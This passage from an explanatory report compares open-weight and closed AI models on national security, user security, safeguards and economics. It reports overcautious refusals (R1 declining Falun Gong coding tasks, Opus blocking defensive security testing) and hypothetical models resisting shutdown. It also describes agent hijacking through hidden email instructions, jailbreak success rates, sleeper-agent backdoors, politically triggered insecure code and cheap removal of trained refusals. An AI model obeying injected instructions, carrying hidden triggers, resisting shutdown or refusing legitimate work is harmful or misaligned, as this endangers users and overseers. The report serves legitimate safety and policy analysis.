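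Open weights are useful to any military, for the reasons that CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* gives for the Pentagon. A military can run the model on its own isolated machines, retrain it on secret data and keep using it after switching contractors. Chinese commanders might want Kimi for the same reasons that American commanders might want Ergo.

### Could a lead in AI research become permanent?

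Spying and surveillance are old problems that AI makes worse. Some people fear something new, which is that one country will automate AI research and pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a lead big enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Applied to countries, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. One country's AI systems become able to do most AI research.
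2. Better AI then makes research faster, which produces better AI, and progress keeps accelerating.
3. Rivals can't copy, steal or independently develop the same advances quickly enough to keep up.
4. The leader turns its better AI into military or economic power before rivals can respond.
5. The leader uses that power to keep rivals from ever catching up.

**Automated research** has the most support, since Anthropic has already declared its own threshold met, partly on the basis of models still to come.

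Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI researchers take six months to double the efficiency of their methods, and that this doubles the amount of research they can do each month. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 4.5 months and about 3.4 months. But if each needs three times as much, the next two take 9 months and 13.5 months, and progress slows down. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress.

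**Catching up** depends on the difference in ability, which can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Chinese developers have been only months behind, but that may be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a follower is six months behind and everyone's effective computing power grows ninefold a year, the rate assumed earlier. The leader is then ahead by a factor of three. If automation doubles the pace of progress for whoever reaches a certain level, the leader will make a year's worth of progress in the six months before the follower reaches that level, and will then be ahead by a factor of nine. If automation made progress ten times as fast, the leader would be five years' worth of progress ahead, a factor of about 59,000.

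Theft could remove much of that lead at once. According to a Financial Times report carried by AsiaOne, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the think tank RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. If the report is right, the leading companies can't count on keeping a decisive model to themselves, although a thief would still need enough chips to use it.

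**Turning AI into power** takes time in most fields. A cyberattack can follow within hours of a discovery, but a new weapon needs factories, testing and trained crews. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate unless the leading country could find and destroy all of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that rivals who expect a lead in AI to bring power also have a reason to sabotage the leading country's data centres while they still can.

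**Stopping rivals from catching up** takes a political decision as well as technical ability. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The comparison with AI is only partial, because the early American stockpile was small and being ahead did not help the United States get further ahead.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 17% chance of being true. These numbers are only illustrative, and very fast acceleration would make the later steps more likely. Even a chance well below 17% would deserve serious planning because the outcome could be irreversible, but it would not justify expecting that being first would bring a permanent lead.

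The United States is currently best placed to gain such a lead because it has the strongest models and the most chips. By this argument, the Chinese government already faces a danger from the United States, while Americans would face one from China only if China overtook them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China. American officials worry about Chinese models for much the same reasons.

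### How secure are Chinese models for their users?

A company in Ohio that builds its customer service on DeepSeek faces a danger even if it has no secrets that would interest a foreign spy, because it relies on a product made under a foreign government's rules and to a foreign developer's security standards.

In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluators ran the DeepSeek weights themselves, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's online service.

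One set of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. CAISI gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples. If a user asks an agent to summarise their email, one message might contain an order to forward the user's passwords. A secure agent would summarise that message without following the order.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, but either difference would be serious for a company that lets an agent read messages from strangers.

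The attacker in these tests could be anyone, including a teenager or a rival firm. The results show that DeepSeek did less to secure its models, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government planned to exploit the models.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A firm whose chatbot runs on R1-0528 therefore risks members of the public getting it to produce something harmful. The 94% figure matters less for judging the risk from criminals who download the weights, because they can train the refusals away.

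**Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The results can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking later that year with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

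The US government had a political purpose in commissioning the DeepSeek evaluation. President Trump had requested it in his AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has since published results much more favorable to a Chinese model, which makes the earlier ones easier to trust.

In July 2026, CAISI ran a similar hijacking test on GLM-5.2. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office, and the evaluators hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. For each task they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks designed for this model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

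Developers can improve a model's security within a year, and weak security isn't inherent to Chinese models or open weights, so a buyer has to look at the particular model.

### Insecure code and hidden backdoors

More worryingly, a foreign model might work well in tests but fail its users in certain circumstances. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 for a similar problem.

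The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases that should have made no difference, such as saying the code was for a bank or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. Each model answered 30,250 times, with five attempts at every task under each of 121 combinations of phrases. Another language model then graded the code for security. A human checked 85 of the grades and found that the grader had recognised vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

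R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no extra phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. In absolute terms, the model wrote about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred.

Each combination of phrases produced only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or in three or four of 120 comparisons, so the figure for Tibet would be weak evidence by itself. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) or Uyghurs, and chance differences would be unlikely to cluster on the Chinese government's most sensitive subjects.

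In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. One version left its administration page open to anyone. A request for a football fan site also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its visible reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without an outside filter, so DeepSeek must have trained this behaviour into the model.

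CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. Training the model to follow the party line may have given it negative associations with these groups, which affected unrelated work. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) pairs the finding with an American example, xAI's Grok. Any developer that trains a model towards a set of opinions risks similar side effects.

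#### Why a backdoor is hard to find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developer trains the model on ordinary examples mixed with examples in which the unwanted behaviour follows the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model to behave well on inputs that had made it misbehave sometimes only taught it to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

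An inspector can search ordinary software for the code that creates a backdoor, but a model's behaviour is spread over many weights, none of which means anything by itself. The inspector can instead try inputs to see whether any trigger a backdoor, but there are far too many to test. Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens allows roughly 4 × 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about 130 years.

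Examining the model's internal activity may work better. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple detector that reads this activity could catch the sleeper agents the company had built. It is unclear whether it would catch a backdoor made by someone who trained the model to evade such detectors.

Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, but their tests could easily have missed one with a rare trigger. A government also has reasons not to put a backdoor in a published model, since researchers can study the file for years, the developer can't withdraw it, and a single discovery could ruin the export business of every Chinese AI company. A backdoor makes more sense in a model that the developer supplies to one important customer. Because backdoors are hard to rule out, there is good reason to avoid a hostile country's models in power grids, weapons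 and intelligence work. Ordinary coding mistakes are probably a bigger threat to a shop's website than a backdoor.

### What running a private copy does and does not remove

Self-hosting, or running the model on one's own machines, removes the dangers that come from the developer's service but not those that come from the weights.

| Danger | Through the developer's service | On the user's own machines |
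|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government reads the user's data | Possible | Removed, if the machines send nothing out |
| The developer changes the model or cuts off access | Possible | Removed for the copy the user has |
| Political bias and trained refusals | Present | Present, unless further training removes them |
| Hijacking through emails and documents | Possible | Possible, but the user decides what the agent can reach |
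| Insecure code or a hidden backdoor | Possible | Possible |

Cutting the machine off from the internet stops a backdoor from sending data abroad, but it doesn't help if the model writes a flawed program that somebody then installs on a connected computer. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing the code as it would a new employee's, and by having a different developer's model check it. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model thoroughly in the setting where the company will use it, rather than relying on general benchmarks.

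Self-hosting also preserves access only to models that have already been released. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a country whose hospitals use Qwen could keep running its copies, but it would have to improve them itself or switch to another model.

### How other governments see American and Chinese AI

Most countries have no frontier developer and must depend on at least one foreign power. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop the program held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. It found that middle powers and emerging economies mostly worry about dependence, foreign companies extracting value from their data and markets, and political subordination.

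When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, other governments mainly saw that the United States had a "kill switch", rather than feeling relieved that Washington took dangerous capabilities seriously. A closed American model may be more secure than an open Chinese one, but its users can lose access overnight on another government's orders, which can't happen with the open model.

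Some governments have chosen Chinese open-weight models for this reason or because they are cheap and good. According to CFG, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa. But CFG warns Europeans that adopting these models uncritically "substitutes one dependency for another". It wants public authorities to buy more from European developers such as France's Mistral, whose models it puts 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. The EU has only 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing power, so it couldn't replace foreign models quickly.

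Countries tend to want guaranteed access to the best foreign models for a few demanding uses, and cheaper models that they control for everything else. Few aim for complete independence. Some hope to bargain with minerals, energy, valuable data or the size of their market. This may work only once, because a supplier that has been pressured will look for alternatives. Others have discussed a "third stack", a shared alternative to American and Chinese technology built on open models, but it would need many governments to agree on standards and buy together.

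The workshop also found that these governments give low priority to large cross-border dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks or AI systems that escape control. That is understandable for a country with urgent economic problems and no say over the AI laboratories, but a failure at one of them could still harm the country.

### Accidents at a foreign developer

A developer could accidentally cause harm abroad. A model with strong hacking skills might break out of a badly isolated test and attack real networks. In a more extreme case, a model might pursue a goal its developer never meant to give it, copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to shut it down. A country that banned the developer's products would still be exposed to both dangers, because the model could harm people who had never used them.

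Some of what a model would need to escape and survive on its own already exists. AISI's tests showed that models can take over small simulated networks without help. An escaped model would also need somewhere to run, and hackers already run AI on other people's machines. Anthropic describes one hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys to AI services. But people directed all these operations. None of these cases involved a model deciding to escape and then surviving on its own, so the likelihood of that remains a matter of judgement.

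Simpler programs have done great damage by spreading further than their makers planned. In 1988, a Cornell student's experimental worm disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it also crippled companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

Secrecy would make an AI accident worse. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. A runaway program leaves no fallout that other countries could trace to its source. They could spend days working out whether they were facing a criminal, a hostile state or an accident, and might retaliate for something nobody meant to do.

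It is hard to say which country's developers are most likely to cause such an accident, because both carelessness and capability raise the risk. CFG notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting safety evaluations like those OpenAI carried out. But American companies have the most capable models and are closest to automating AI research. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. For China, India or the EU, the most worrying foreign developer could well be American.

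Unlike espionage, accidents are something the foreign government also wants to prevent. China would gain nothing from a model escaping Moonshot's control and would probably suffer first. This gives rival governments a reason to share methods for containing dangerous models and to warn each other quickly when containment fails, even while they spy on each other.

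## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Most safeguards don't survive the release of a model's weights. Release removes every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers, leaving only the behavior trained into the weights and the knowledge kept out of them. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, often at little cost. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, so the most promising remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this works better for biology than for hacking.

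### What goes and what stays

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the protections that do not apply to a private copy of a model, including request limits and watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output that identify where it came from). Without logs or watermarks, investigators find it harder to trace an attack to a particular model.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | In a private copy |
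|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Active | Gone |
| Monitoring, request limits and account bans | Active | Gone |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Reach only users who install them |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present until someone trains them away |
| Missing knowledge | Missing | Missing until someone supplies it |

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it announced that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the trained refusals are included in the downloadable weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of testing with security partners, then published them under an MIT licence.

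Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them after the model has learned the things it will refuse to discuss, so removing them doesn't require teaching it anything new. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, since the licence lets that person publish the altered model for everyone else. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*).

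Users can also weaken refusals by accident. In their earlier report, Özcan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes damaged its safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents therefore can't assume that the model still refuses what it refused before.

### How well GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refuse

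In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of cyber test and got very different results. In one, it sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

In the other test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten of ExploitBench's browser attacks, with up to 300 turns per task, and never refused. So the requests it turns down are mostly those that sound criminal. An attacker who doesn't mention the purpose gets help, as does a legitimate security tester who asks for the same thing.

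GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI graded only whether the model answered and how fully, so a detailed wrong answer scored the same as a detailed correct one. The results therefore don't show how useful GLM-5.2 would be to someone making a weapon.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users face, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. Z.ai's service might have blocked more. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers only wrote prompts and left the trained refusals in place.

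The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a starker result from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

CAISI, by contrast, saw GLM-5.2 refuse most malicious requests. The difference probably comes from how openly each request stated a harmful purpose. SaferAI gave the model tasks to carry out, and CAISI saw no refusals on its own agent tasks either. Opus 4.7's refusals also have a drawback, because a company checking its own defences might have run into them too.

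Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and CAISI had found the previous GLM model moderately robust to public jailbreaks, so the results may depend heavily on the choice of techniques and requests. Even if GLM-5.3 had resisted every attempt, a defender would have learned little about what happens after someone retrains the model.

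### Erasing or locking a skill after training

If refusals only hide a skill, a developer could try to remove the skill itself. **Unlearning** means training a finished model further until it does badly on one subject, while checking that it still does well on others. But a model that has lost the skill can look just like one that has only stopped showing it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A little further training can then bring those abilities back. The paper adds that unlearning is hard to evaluate and can badly damage the rest of the model.

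**Tamper resistance** aims to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for a θ that meets two conditions:

- the error on useful tasks is low with weights θ
- the error on dangerous tasks is still high with weights A(θ)

This can protect against attacks like the simulated ones, but a real attacker may train for longer or differently. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known method of this kind out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had also found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

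The researchers tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. It suppressed the unwanted knowledge well as long as nobody changed the weights. But the protection quickly failed when they trained the protected models further on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. That text couldn't have taught the dangerous material, so the models must have retained it.

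Researchers have had trouble comparing such defences because each study used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that defences against fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple attacks.

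*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations. For those models, a buyer or a government can read how often the original model refuses requests, but not how much work it would take to make it stop refusing.

Özcan and colleagues argue that it is far too early to dismiss these methods, and that companies that publish weights should invest much more in them. That seems right as a research programme. No defence could be absolute, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could teach the model the missing skill from scratch. But a defence that made an attack a thousand times more expensive would still be very valuable. So far there is little evidence that any method applied after training does this.

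### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

Their full filter has two stages. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology, and a simple program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document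 the program had flagged, which was 8 to 9% of the total.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model being trained. Training a model with 104 billion active weights, such as Kimi K3, takes about 15 times as much computation per token as training these small models did. The same filter would then take less than 0.1% of the training computation, which is too little to be a good reason not to filter.

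#### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are close to dangerous biology but harmless in themselves. A model can easily beat chance on such tests without knowing the facts. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

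On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking worked slightly better there. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 training steps. The models substantially resisted this training throughout. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps, often much sooner. Training on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

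This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor per hour. A state or a rich criminal group could spend thousands of times as much, and the result does not show that the safeguard would stop them.

The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public test. A frontier model has far more knowledge of chemistry and general biology and reasons much better, so it might work out some of the missing facts. Only an experiment at that scale could settle this, and it would be very expensive. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how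 well the filter worked.

#### Giving the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, so the two defences complement each other. None of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied passages.

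O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can look up the passage could read it without the model. That is only partly reassuring. A novice may find a paper but not understand it, or may follow it but not know why the experiment failed, and a capable model would help most with those problems. The argument is stronger for the small models in this study, since they could do little more than answer questions.

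The team also tried to improve on filtering by having Claude rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and mixing the false versions into the last stage of training. Filtering alone worked better. Adding the fake papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps because the papers still made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

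Text about biological threats is a small and distinctive part of what people have written. Developers can find most of it by searching for a list of technical terms, and a model trained without it can still write software, translate contracts and teach biology to school pupils.

Filtering makes a model less useful to some legitimate users. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models still knew harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the filtered material. Their finding that the models kept unrelated abilities therefore doesn't measure how much a vaccine researcher would lose. A developer could reasonably accept that loss in a general model, since such researchers are few and could get approved access to a closed model.

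Hacking has no similar boundary. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to find it and understand what it lets an intruder do, which is also a large part of an attack. Anthropic calls cybersecurity a particularly challenging area for safeguards because it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models. A filter that kept out everything useful to a hacker would remove much of the available text on operating systems, networks and software repairs. The resulting model would be bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

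An attacker could also restore a model's missing hacking skills more easily than its missing biological knowledge, because a computer can check the model's practice attacks within seconds. A laboratory may need days or weeks to check a biological procedure, and each attempt uses materials and labour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, since it remained good at attacking simulated networks after Moonshot had reduced its hacking skills. But it isn't a clean test of filtering, because removing hacking material from K3's further training could not remove what K3 had already learned. A clean test would need a frontier model whose developer had filtered the data from the start of training.

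For now, a developer that wants to publish a strong model has a plausible way to reduce the biological danger, but no comparable way to reduce the cyber danger without making the model less useful.

### Filters at the hosting company

Most users of the largest open-weight models go through a hosting company, which can block requests much as a closed developer would. Mistral's tool for this, Shieldstral, is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. A smaller checker costs the host less to run alongside the main model.

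Many companies may offer the same open-weight model, and users blocked by one host's filter will go to the host with the loosest rules. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a "dark economy" of hosts that sell access to open-weight models, like the existing criminal markets in malware and stolen passwords. The high cost of hardware would then protect the public much less than it does now, because one criminal host could serve thousands of customers.

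Cloud companies that rent out bare machines can do less, because they don't normally read what a customer types into a privately installed model.

De Gregorio suggests a compromise in which developers publish the core weights but keep the most sensitive components, or the ability to fine-tune for cyber operations, behind access controls. De Gregorio admits that this is technically challenging. Part of the model would also no longer be open, and outsiders could try to train a replacement for it.

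Filters at reputable hosts are still worth having because they stop careless and impulsive misuse and leave records that investigators can use. They are much less useful against an organised group that has planned an attack and can choose a host without filters.

### Closed models get jailbroken and stolen too

Safeguards on closed models also fail, so a fair comparison with open-weight models can't assume that they always work. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers several leading models, found all of them highly vulnerable to adversarial testing. In the worst case, they responded safely less than 6% of the time. Criminals have already used closed American models to break into companies and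 government bodies.

The developer of a closed model can respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 so that it can review them. Suppose an attacker needs two weeks to find a jailbreak and the developer blocks it one week later. The attacker then has working access about a third of the time, and risks losing the account or alerting the police. With an uncensored open-weight model, the attacker always has access and nobody is monitoring its use. The advantage of a closed model depends on how quickly its developer notices and fixes problems, so a developer that ignores jailbreak reports loses much of that advantage.

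Even safeguards that sometimes fail give people some time to act. AISI's July study pointed to the period in which those with access to the best closed systems can act before the same hacking abilities may become available without safeguards.

**Theft** is the other weakness, because a thief gets the bare weights, just as if the developer had published them. The best-funded intelligence services are the most likely to succeed. For models at its lower cyber and biological thresholds, Google recommends security only slightly above a level designed to stop opportunistic criminals rather than a determined state.

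A theft usually gives the weights to one group, which has good reasons to keep them to itself, while publication gives them to everyone at once. Keeping a model closed is therefore a fairly good way to deny it to ordinary criminals and small terrorist groups, but a much less reliable way to deny it to a major power. If a thief leaks the file, as someone leaked LLaMA in 2023, the weights become as widely available as if they had been published.

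Filtering the training data would also help if a closed model were stolen, since the model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a closed developer could keep the removed biology in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. Vaccine researchers would still get answers, and a thief would have to steal both the model and the database to get the same information.

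## What is gained by publishing the weights of the strongest models?

Publishing weights makes AI cheaper, lets people run it privately and gives them a copy that no company or government can take back. It also helps safety researchers and people who defend computer networks, and it may stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Most of these benefits don't require a frontier model, because a smaller model, or one a few months behind, would provide much the same savings, privacy and permanent access. The case for releasing the strongest models therefore depends mainly on the benefits for network defence and for limiting concentrated power, for which there is less evidence.

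### The industry letter of July 2026

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports spread that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which never mentions China. They argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

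Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and the list later grew to more than 250 names. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. The interests vary with the kind of company:

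| Kind of signer | Examples | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More buyers for chips, at a time when Nvidia's largest customers want to design their own |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI | Models to sell without the cost of training them |
| Makers of AI products | Replit, Perplexity | Cheaper models, and bargaining power over OpenAI and Anthropic |
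| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to release their own models |
| Mostly closed developers | OpenAI, Google | Less risk that the government will decide which models they may offer |

Anthropic was the most prominent absentee. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models.

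Lambert lists scientific progress, fear of concentrated power and a belief in freedom, alongside commercial interest, as motives for supporting open models, and gives science as a main reason for building them. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, also signed the letter.

### Lower prices and more competition

Any company with enough servers can host a model whose weights are public, if the licence allows it. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. Open models also cost less per task in AISI's hacking tests.

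The strongest open-weight models are not always so cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a standard set of tests, on six models in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
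| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |

K3 cost 57% less than Fable 5, but nearly four times as much as Grok 4.5, a closed model. It cost more than Grok 4.5 partly because it generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Publishing the weights didn't immediately start a price war, perhaps because K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

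#### How much people use open models

According to MIT Sloan, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter sent nearly 80% of their tokens to closed models in 2025, even though open models cost 87% less. Taboga estimates that by late July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold in eighteen months, because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold.

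The change looks smaller when measured by spending. At the average prices in the 2025 data ($1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones), closed models with 23% of the tokens would still receive about 70% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, so other businesses have probably moved more slowly.

Alibaba claimed in August that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that this is about a third more than Hugging Face had recorded. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives 2026 totals of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, both far below even Hugging Face's lower count for Qwen. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands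 of times and a host can serve a million customers from one copy.

It is also unclear how much lower prices increase use. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* estimates that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. The first figure compares different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, so it is weak evidence of how use changes when one model gets cheaper.

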